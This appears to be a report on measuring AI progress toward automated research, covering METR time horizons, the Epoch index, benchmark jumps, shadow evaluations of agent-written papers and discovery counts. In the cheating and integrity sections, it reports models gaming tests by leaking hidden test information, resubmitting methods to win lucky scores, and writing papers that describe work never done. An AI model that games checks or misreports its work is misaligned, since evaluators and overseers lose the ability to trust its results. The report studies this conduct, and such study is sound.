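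The 80% horizon gives later dates because it starts at 70 minutes instead of 12 hours. METR finds very similar trends at the two success rates, so the 80% horizon should stay about 3.4 doublings behind, which is 10 months at the fastest rate and 22 months at the slowest.

Part of this gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may come from the shape of the curve. Strong models sometimes fail tasks that should be very easy for them, and the formula can fit those failures only with a shallow slope. METR tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. Using other reasonable curves also tended to bring the two horizons closer together.

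An 80% success rate is still too low for some research. Kwa notes that when mistakes are serious and hard to detect, automating a task may only be worthwhile if the success rate is above 98%. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with fewer than 1% of them faulty. METR's whole January set has fewer than 300 tasks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

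Epoch AI builds its index with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index of the same type:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

For the ECI, s is the score a model should get on a benchmark, θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise with ability. An algorithm looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. The models need not have taken the same tests. If several models took both an old test and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is, and Epoch AI can then compare models that took only one of them. The units are arbitrary, and the scale is fixed by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

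On the public index, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and OpenAI's o1 scored about 142 in December 2024. By September 2026, Lee reported a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. That was about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of roughly 8 points a year. Epoch AI's later estimate, with data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. The index has therefore kept rising at nearly twice its earlier rate for about two years.

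The ECI and the time horizon show a similar recent pace of progress. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 or 15 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months. Linear growth in the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in hours, so the same progress can look steady or explosive depending on the unit charted. The similarity is only modest support for either series, since both rely heavily on programming and other tasks with answers that are easy to check.

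A single score also hides differences between subjects. Lee gives Astra 170 on a version of the index for mathematics but 164 on one for software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. At the present rate, a three-point lead equals less than three months of progress.

### Straight lines and hyperbolas

A change of slope could be a single step up to a faster constant rate, or the visible part of a curve that keeps getting steeper. Epoch AI tried to distinguish these in April 2026 by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, the mathematics index and an index from WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming. One candidate was a straight line. Another was the hyperbola

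y = a + b/(t₀ − t)

which rises ever faster and becomes infinite at the date t₀. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, measured its error in predicting the next six months, added another observation and repeated the process.

A single straight line predicted the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index less well than curves that allow acceleration. Two straight lines predicted them best, one for reasoning models, which produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

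WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. The benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on this kind of work. But the series includes only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed an acceleration.

The comparison is good evidence that progress sped up on programming and mathematics, but much weaker evidence about the next decade. The pair of lines implies a constant rate from now on, yet several curves that keep bending upward predicted the six-month results nearly as well. Epoch AI says that it can't determine a precise growth rate. The split between reasoning and other models was also made in hindsight, so a forecaster in early 2024 could not have drawn the second line.

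METR did a similar comparison on horizons up to March 2025 and found that exponential growth fitted far better than either a linear or a hyperbolic trend in hours. Epoch AI's comparison uses the logarithm of the horizon, so METR's exponential is a straight line there. With an extra year of data and a different set of candidate trends, the preferred fit changed from one straight line to two. The choice of trend greatly affects long forecasts. Kwa points out that in the AI Futures Project's model, changing how quickly doubling times shrink can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

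### Jumps on single benchmarks

Results on individual tests have been much less regular. ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent in an unfamiliar game without instructions, so the agent has to discover the rules and the goal. People solve essentially all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same standard conditions.

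Astra also scored 99.9% with an adapter. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the adapter lets the model keep its reasoning between moves, while the standard test deletes it after every move so that models from different companies face the same conditions. The 37-point difference therefore comes from the set-up, since the model is the same. Comparing the adapter's score with the 0.5% from March mixes this effect with progress over time.

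The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. Between those dates, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the later score is on 43 Tier 4 problems instead of the original 50. But errors on that scale can't explain much of the gain. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a 5% score overall would have been about 9% on the rest.

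Jumps like these can happen while the index rises steadily. In Epoch AI's formula, a model's score on a benchmark with a = 0.3 rises from about 10% to about 90% when the model's ability rises 15 points, which takes roughly a year at the current rate. The gain on FrontierMath Tier 4 would require a somewhat steeper benchmark, with a at about 0.4. The gain on ARC-AGI-3 took less than half the time and would require a value of about 0.8. Either scores on that test are unusually sensitive to ability, or models improved faster at this kind of game than in general.

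A forecaster can learn little from a score near zero. It shows that a benchmark is still too hard for the models, but not how far they are from solving it. In March 2026, a score of 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 was compatible with both rapid success and years of failure.

### Too few long tasks

METR has the fewest tasks at the lengths that matter most for measuring recent models. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. Because the topics of the tasks were public, a company could lengthen its model's horizon by training on similar material, perhaps without intending to. The January 2026 update added longer tasks, but METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more, and none takes longer than 30 hours.

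A few tasks can shift a result considerably. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, it fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from the five tasks that METR takes from RE-Bench, a collection of machine-learning research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Barry thinks the model may simply be good at this kind of optimisation problem.

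Kwa, who co-wrote the original paper, answered the complaint in a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. Good tasks are expensive to make, so the team made about as few as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable. Kwa adds that the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so moderate errors in their lengths have little effect on the doubling time.

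An independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports him. It allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable, because a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. If the same factor applied to every model, it would shift the forecast date by 1.2 doubling times, or three and a half months at the fastest rate.

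An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious, because it would change the slope. METR's Tom Cunningham has warned that most of the longer tasks have no recorded human completion times, so the organisation could be misjudging the acceleration of 2025. ErnestScribbler argues that if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look too short, and the true horizon would have grown faster than the chart shows. He has asked METR for the data to test this.

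### Cheating

As models improve, they find more ways to pass a test without doing the task. In June 2026, METR ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one case, the model's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) says the measured horizon depends heavily on how it detects and treats such attempts.

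METR has no entirely satisfactory way to score runs in which a model cheats. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do, while counting them as failures may understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people review before the scores are settled. This should remove obvious cheating, but it adds human judgement to a test whose main attraction was automatic scoring.

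GPT-5.6 Sol's record suggests that the cheating rate can rise from one model to the next, so the way cheating is scored can affect the trend's slope as well as its level. If every model cheated equally often, the slope would hardly change. Prompts can also influence how often a model cheats, which makes results from different test set-ups harder to compare.

By September, METR was using other tests for its advance evaluations. Its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments to rate. These tasks are closer to an AI developer's work, but five are too few to produce a curve comparable with the earlier series.

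### Tidy tasks and other kinds of work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite test of success. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* challenges the widespread use of the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR also rejects that reading. It compares a two-hour task in its set to two hours of work by a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project. Someone who already knows the code could finish faster, and Naam estimates the difference at up to ten times.

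Automatic scoring adds to the problem. A study in METR's *Notes* of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified found that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written solutions that passed the automatic tests. Kwa also thinks that choosing tasks carefully cannot fully prevent overestimates, because any task a computer can grade can also be used for reinforcement learning. To avoid overestimating models, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies use in training, and those companies have far more money to spend on tasks.

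The November update is a partial response, since it includes tasks that call for judgement. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks but said the field needs much more work of this kind.

A constant gap between tests and real work would only push back the forecast dates. Naam's 33-fold gap at OpenAI equals about five doublings, or 15 months at the fastest rate. The disagreement is about the growth rate, because he argues that the horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks has grown much more slowly than the horizon on tests.

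METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two hours in software but about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

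If the trends are parallel, a field that is 40 to 100 times behind would reach today's software horizon after five to seven doublings, which would take about a year and a half at the fastest rate and about three years at the slowest. But the data for many of the other fields are less reliable than METR's own, and the comparison doesn't include laboratory experiments. A task's length also doesn't always indicate its difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although better-paid jobs should generally take longer.

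### A one-off gain from reinforcement learning

Some forecasters accept the recent measurements but expect the pace to slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January 2026 update, estimates that time horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold under METR's old estimate. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of compute spending.

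The argument depends on how fast a small budget can grow. Suppose a developer spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning, and its total training compute grows fourfold a year. If it raises the share to 50% over two years, the compute for reinforcement learning grows 800-fold, or about 28-fold a year. After that, the share can at most double, so compute for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total. If the rapid growth caused the steeper slope, the slope should become shallower when that growth slows.

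Progress accelerated on three of the four measures in Epoch AI's study when reasoning models appeared, and the fourth used a set-up that recent reinforcement learning had not targeted. This fits the view that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration. But developers also began to use much more compute per answer during the same months, and the data can't separate the two causes. Compute per answer can rise quickly from a low base, so part of the gain from it may be temporary.

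The slowdown had not appeared in the public ECI by September 2026, which counts against the earliest version of the forecast but does not rule out a slowdown in 2027. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites unreleased models in rejecting another reading of the public models, in which there was a jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate. Anthropic's version of the index, which includes unreleased models, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to The Indian Express.

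A slowdown would also delay distant milestones much more than near ones. Suppose the horizon doubles every 89 days for a year from February 2026 and every 196 days after that. It would still reach a working month in January 2027, before the slowdown begins, but it would take about 33 months instead of 22 to reach a working year of 2,000 hours.

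## Controlled tests of AI on research tasks

METR's time horizon and the ECI combine results from many tasks, few of which resemble a whole research project. A more direct test is to give an agent a research job, limit its time and budget, and compare its result with what people achieve. Agents have surpassed skilled people on several jobs that a computer can score, but so far they have mostly failed on jobs that experts have to judge.

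### Engineering with an automatic score

*When AI builds itself* describes an engineering test that Anthropic runs on every model it releases. The company gives Claude a program that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the original correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

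The speed-up rose from 3 times to 52 times in eleven months, which is just over four doublings, or one every 2.7 months. That is close to METR's fastest doubling time for the time horizon, but the resemblance means little. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. An agent can make a program 50 times as fast if the program wastes 98% of its running time, but not if it is already near its limit. Real training would therefore not speed up by anything like this factor. The comparison between models is more reliable, because they all started from the same code. The human figure covers one working day, so it doesn't show what a person could do in several weeks.

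Agents have also become good at reproducing published results. In CORE-Bench, an agent gets a paper's code and data and must reproduce its results. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly perfect scores fifteen months later. This work is useful, but the agent doesn't choose the question, method or analysis, and it can reproduce a result perfectly even if the paper's conclusion is wrong.

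*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists many more tests of this kind. In one, the company Prime Intellect had agents search for ways to train a small language model faster, and reported that they beat its human baseline. Another, PostTrainBench, asks agents to improve small models within a fixed time. According to a note on its leaderboard, people had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early, so even an automatically scored test can depend on human help.

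### Research with a defined target

Agents can do more of the research themselves when people set only the goal. In April 2026, Anthropic published a test in which agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise the training of a stronger one. The test measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute.

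Anthropic calls this an open-ended project because the agents proposed their own hypotheses and designed every experiment. Kirgis and colleagues classify it as a verifiable task, which fits better because people chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents could always check whether a change had helped. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

A larger study followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether agents could train ten known faults out of AI models. The faults included deception, making unsupported claims and sycophancy, which is giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, in a repeated cycle:

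1. The agent reads a shared survey of the literature and a leaderboard of earlier results, then chooses a training method.
2. It writes a short paper that describes the method before any result exists, so it cannot adjust the explanation afterwards.
3. A separate AI monitor reads the code and rejects forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model.
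4. The agent trains a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result where all five agents can see it.

The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

c = (s − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

Here s₀ is the model's score before the new training, s is its score afterwards, and 1 is a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of c over three to five benchmarks, so an agent gained little by excelling on one benchmark and neglecting the rest. A method with c values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 gets 0.36 overall, while one with 0.5 on all three gets 0.5.

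For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains persisted when the researchers applied the methods they had selected to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety research to propose methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good the method is. If 150 methods were equally good and measurement error had a standard deviation of 2 points, the top score would be about 5 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and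 do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

The study also includes a fairer comparison of human and AI ideas. Agents started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. A good starting idea may not matter much when every attempt is scored within an hour, because the agent can quickly replace a bad one. The agents also stayed close to known methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals were versions of a single approach from the literature.

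The monitors detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. The study reports no methods from the cheating attempts.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. On the ten faults the audit covered, Sonnet 5 did much of the work of aligning a stronger model, a task that matters for recursive self-improvement. However, Sonnet 5 had optimised for that audit.

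All these experiments depend on an existing measure that can be checked quickly. If nobody has noticed a fault, an agent has no score to improve. If a fault appeared only after two days of work, each trial would take about 100 times as long as a 30-minute training run, so an agent could try only about 1% as many ideas in the same time.

### Open problems in mathematics

A computer can check a formal proof even when nobody knew the answer beforehand, so AI can be tested strictly on unsolved problems in mathematics. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, published by Epoch AI on 1 September 2026, introduced a test of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or promoted. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős problems, chose them from 652 that were still open. He included only problems whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

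In *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, an AI agent must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. It gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. The list of problems is fixed in advance, so the results include failures, which announcements of AI discoveries tend to leave out.

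An early version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, some with more money or a different set-up, and it solved three more problems:

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47–$271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154–$249 |
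| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra's score of 2 out of 68 against 0 is unlikely to be luck. The scores alone don't establish this, but Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts, while the four other models failed in all eight of theirs. Spending more money helped with a few problems but not with most. Astra completed another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems and solved none of them. The five solutions cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 each, compared with roughly $10,000 each under the original rules.

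OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices at the time of the benchmark run, so the software calculated its costs at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which were about half as high. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected the costs and excluded a solution to problem 1 that had cost $405. But during the run, the agent was working from a figure of about $140 remaining when it had already spent the full $300, and it might have worked differently with the correct figure.

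Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, whose problems have known answers, but 3% on these open problems. The two scores are not strictly comparable because the budgets and answer formats differ. However, a computer can check the answers to both sets, so a difference in checkability cannot explain the gap. A reliable check helps developers train a model and lets an agent recognise success, but the agent still has to find the proof.

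Results on easier new problems fall in between. Adamczewski and Bloom cite First Proof, a project that uses problems mathematicians have solved in their own work but not published. In its second round, four AI systems submitted answers, and expert referees passed at least one answer to 7 of the 10 problems.

The Erdős benchmark may understate mathematical ability, because an agent can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. Bloom's taste also shaped the list, and seven of the problems concern one type of number set. The benchmark also doesn't test whether an agent can ask a good question, which many mathematicians consider harder than answering one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved a combined 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in one large release of proofs by OpenAI.

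### Two unpublished papers

Most research can't be scored automatically, so Kirgis and colleagues used human graders. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. They gave each question to an agent, then asked the researchers who wrote each paper to grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. In this design, which they call a shadow evaluation, the agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the same question.

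The first question was how a language model's personas are structured and how to control them. The second was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. The original authors wrote out the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets.

Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 inside OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents. It had six days, $3,000 in language model credits, additional credits for rented processors, and access to the open web. It could start other agents as assistants and get reviews of its drafts from a separate AI reviewer and three outside reviewing tools. The researchers intervened to fix a software bug, extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable final draft.

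The graders rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper received a 2 and the detector paper a 1. The graders rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5, respectively. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, called its experiments and methodological choices "bizarre, and hard to understand".

The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments, repairing faulty rented machines and producing complete papers. Their literature reviews impressed the graders, and their first hypotheses resembled the graders' own early ideas. The graders also judged a few minor findings relevant.

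The projects went wrong when the first experiments gave poor results. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The detector agent used artificial changes to the data to rule out six approaches within 14 hours, and it did not resume the search in the remaining four days. It wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, objected that the failure of a few signals does not show that none would work. Both agents started with their most ambitious idea and dropped ideas on little evidence, so they ended up with their least interesting ones.

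The AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but it listed the fatal ones among many minor ones. The two agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats rather than changing course. Either could have handed the question to a new assistant with no memory of the failed attempts, but they rarely used assistants this way.

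They also managed time and money badly. Both spent less than half of their $3,000, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection from the AI reviewer. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

The agents were mostly honest, however. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a shorter account of the study, reports that the team spent more than a hundred hours analysing the logs and found no sign that the main agents had hidden or misrepresented results. Assistants invented or distorted results five times, and the main agent caught every case.

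Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software. This agent found and used a real dataset in which the data had shifted, which the first agent had mostly failed to do. Its experiments were again weak, and it contributed nothing new. It spent all its credits in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. The Claude agents had the opposite problem, so the common weakness seems to be poor planning rather than excessive caution about spending.

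### How much two cases can show

Two rejections are a very small sample. An agent whose papers were accepted three times out of four would still get two rejections in a row about 6% of the time. The study's stronger evidence is how clearly the papers failed and the similar mistakes in the logs.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. They were also co-authors of the study. The core team disclosed that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. To reduce the risk of bias, the team published the reviews, and it released the agents' files and logs except where a paper was still private.

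A bigger gap in the design is the lack of a human comparison. The original authors took months, and other people given the same questions and only six days might also have failed. But the time limit may not explain the agents' failure, since they left much of their budget unspent and the graders objected to their choice of experiments rather than the number.

Better software or a stronger model might also have helped. The bug in OpenClaw forced 19 restarts over the two projects, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. Earlier trial runs without extended reasoning had produced much worse papers, so some changes to the set-up clearly matter. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited Claude Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. The agents also had to submit a paper whatever happened, which may have led them to report weak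 negative results.

Before the experiment, twelve of the co-authors estimated the chance of a weak acceptance or better, and their median estimate was 30%. Nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix, which proved too pessimistic.

### A larger test with scientists' own criteria

*Into the Unknown* (2026) covers more cases and fields. Scientists at US Department of Energy laboratories each contributed an unpublished idea for following up their own work and listed conditions that a good follow-up paper would have to meet, so graders could use a checklist without knowing the right answer. Nine leading agents wrote 15 papers each, in fields including plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions.

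114 of them also failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. The agents in the shadow evaluations behaved far better, possibly because Kirgis and colleagues had told their main agent to check its assistants' work, but the two studies differ in so many ways that this is a guess.

An all-or-nothing standard hides partial progress, as with the 50-step tasks discussed earlier, so a total of zero does not show how close the agents came. The integrity failures are more informative because they show that a paper that looks complete is poor evidence that the agent did the research.

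False claims about experiments leave traces in the records, but other errors may be harder to detect. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that some parts of AI safety research are hard to supervise, so automated work could contain systematic mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice. If so, expert approval would also be an imperfect measure of success.

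### AI-written papers that passed peer review

Several companies have pointed to accepted papers as evidence that AI can already do research. The Tokyo company Sakana AI built AI Scientist-v2, which chooses ideas, runs experiments and writes the paper. Kirgis and colleagues report that three of its papers went to double-blind review in 2025 at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand. Workshops often accept preliminary work, so their standards are lower than the main conference's.

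Intology, another company, reported that its Zochi system had a paper accepted in the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. That is a higher standard, but people helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the referees.

Even at the best conferences, acceptance is a noisy signal. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees judge the same papers. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the review. Reviewers don't have to check every detail, and many aren't experts on the paper's exact question.

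A company can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that are accepted. If each paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, at least one of ten will be accepted 89% of the time. Sakana's test is more informative than most such claims because the number of papers it submitted, three, is public.

The workshop result and the shadow evaluations are therefore compatible. An agent can sometimes write a paper good enough to pass a few hours of workshop review, and still fail when people who know the question well apply the standard of a main conference. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports a roughly similar result for a coding agent that chose its own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers favourable or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty. Those ratings were not calibrated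 against human decisions.

### Trials of AI helping people

Researchers can also measure uplift directly by comparing the work of people who are allowed to use AI with the work of people who aren't. METR's first trial, in 2025, recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. This mismatch is the trial's best-known result and a reason to distrust surveys of productivity. The 19% estimate applies to the models of early 2025.

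A follow-up with newer models suggests the opposite. METR reports that these models appear to speed programmers up materially, but it no longer considers the method reliable. Some programmers refused to take part or withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to help and did not want to risk working without it. The trial therefore missed the tasks on which AI was most useful.

Suppose a programmer's tasks are all equally long, and AI halves the time for half of them and saves 10% on the rest. The true saving is 30%. If the programmer submits only the tasks where AI saves 10%, even a perfectly randomised trial will show a saving of 10%. Randomisation makes the comparison fair among the tasks in the trial, but it can't correct for the ones people leave out. As AI becomes more useful, people have more reason to leave tasks out, so the bias grows with the effect the trial is meant to measure.

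Programmers also now run several agents at once. If a programmer works on three tasks in parallel and finishes them all in three hours, each is timed at three hours, even though the programmer completes one task per hour on average. METR is exploring other measures, including automatic analysis of records of work with coding agents.

The main randomised evidence in the laboratory sciences comes from a trial that Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026. In the trial, 153 novices attempted a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory, with help from either mid-2025 AI models or only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core series, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The results do not rule out a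 moderate benefit, and the trial provides little evidence about experienced scientists or newer models.

### Whether the gap is shrinking

Progress is easy to see on research whose results can be checked. Speed-ups on Anthropic's training code rose from 3-fold to 52-fold in eleven months, and the newest of five models was the first to solve any of Bloom's chosen problems. Measuring progress on open-ended research would require giving the same test to several generations of models. But the shadow evaluations have covered two models from the same summer, and *Into the Unknown* tested its nine agents against a standard that none of them met.

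Anthropic has the closest thing to a series of results over time. It collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn in sessions with Claude. It gave various models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which was also given the session's outcome, compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

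A gain of 13 points in five months suggests that judgement is improving, but the result is fragile. With 129 cases, each percentage has a standard error of about 4 points. Anthropic also chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, which favours the model. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. Choosing one next step is also much easier than running a project for six days, because the agent does not have to deal with the consequences of its earlier mistakes.

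Evidence from political science suggests that AI is improving at some parts of open-ended work sooner than others. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to choose better questions. They also repeat a claim that AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. That claim is hard to reconcile with AI's failures on whole projects, unless the underlying test measures short decisions, as Anthropic's does. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concluded "No" based on early evidence from a new test called InnovationEval.

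The gap therefore exists as of late 2026, but its rate of change is unknown. The results are consistent with steady improvement that has not yet reached the standard of a good paper, but also with a weakness that current training methods barely reduce. Grading partial success would help distinguish these explanations, as would repeated shadow evaluations. Kirgis and colleagues plan more of these evaluations with newer models.

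They also point out that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development requires open-ended research. If most progress comes from improving well-defined measures, agents could speed it up considerably while still failing to write a good paper. But the failures in the shadow evaluations are a direct obstacle to any progress that depends on knowing when to abandon a line of work.

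## The public record of AI-assisted discoveries

If AI is already speeding up research, discoveries should be arriving faster than before. Company announcements are poor evidence of this because they do not show what people would have found without AI. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, an August 2026 note by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush for METR, instead collects dated series of discoveries and looks for changes in slope.

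They found that the discovery of software vulnerabilities has accelerated sharply and that discovery in mathematics has probably accelerated too. They found no clear acceleration in optimisation, the search for faster or more efficient programs and algorithms.

Cunningham and Rush chose January 2026 as a plausible date for AI to start having a visible effect. They mainly compared the total number of discoveries before and after that date. The total includes work in which AI helped without credit, and it stays the same if AI only finds things that people would have found at the same time. But it can rise for other reasons, such as more people searching. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush audited the results but expect that some mistakes remain.

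### Software vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could exploit. Developers usually publish a dated notice of each vulnerability once they have a fix, so the counts are more complete than most. The table's last column shows the 2026 figures as a yearly rate.

| Software | Found in 2025 | Found in 2026 | 2026 rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8.3 times |
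| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

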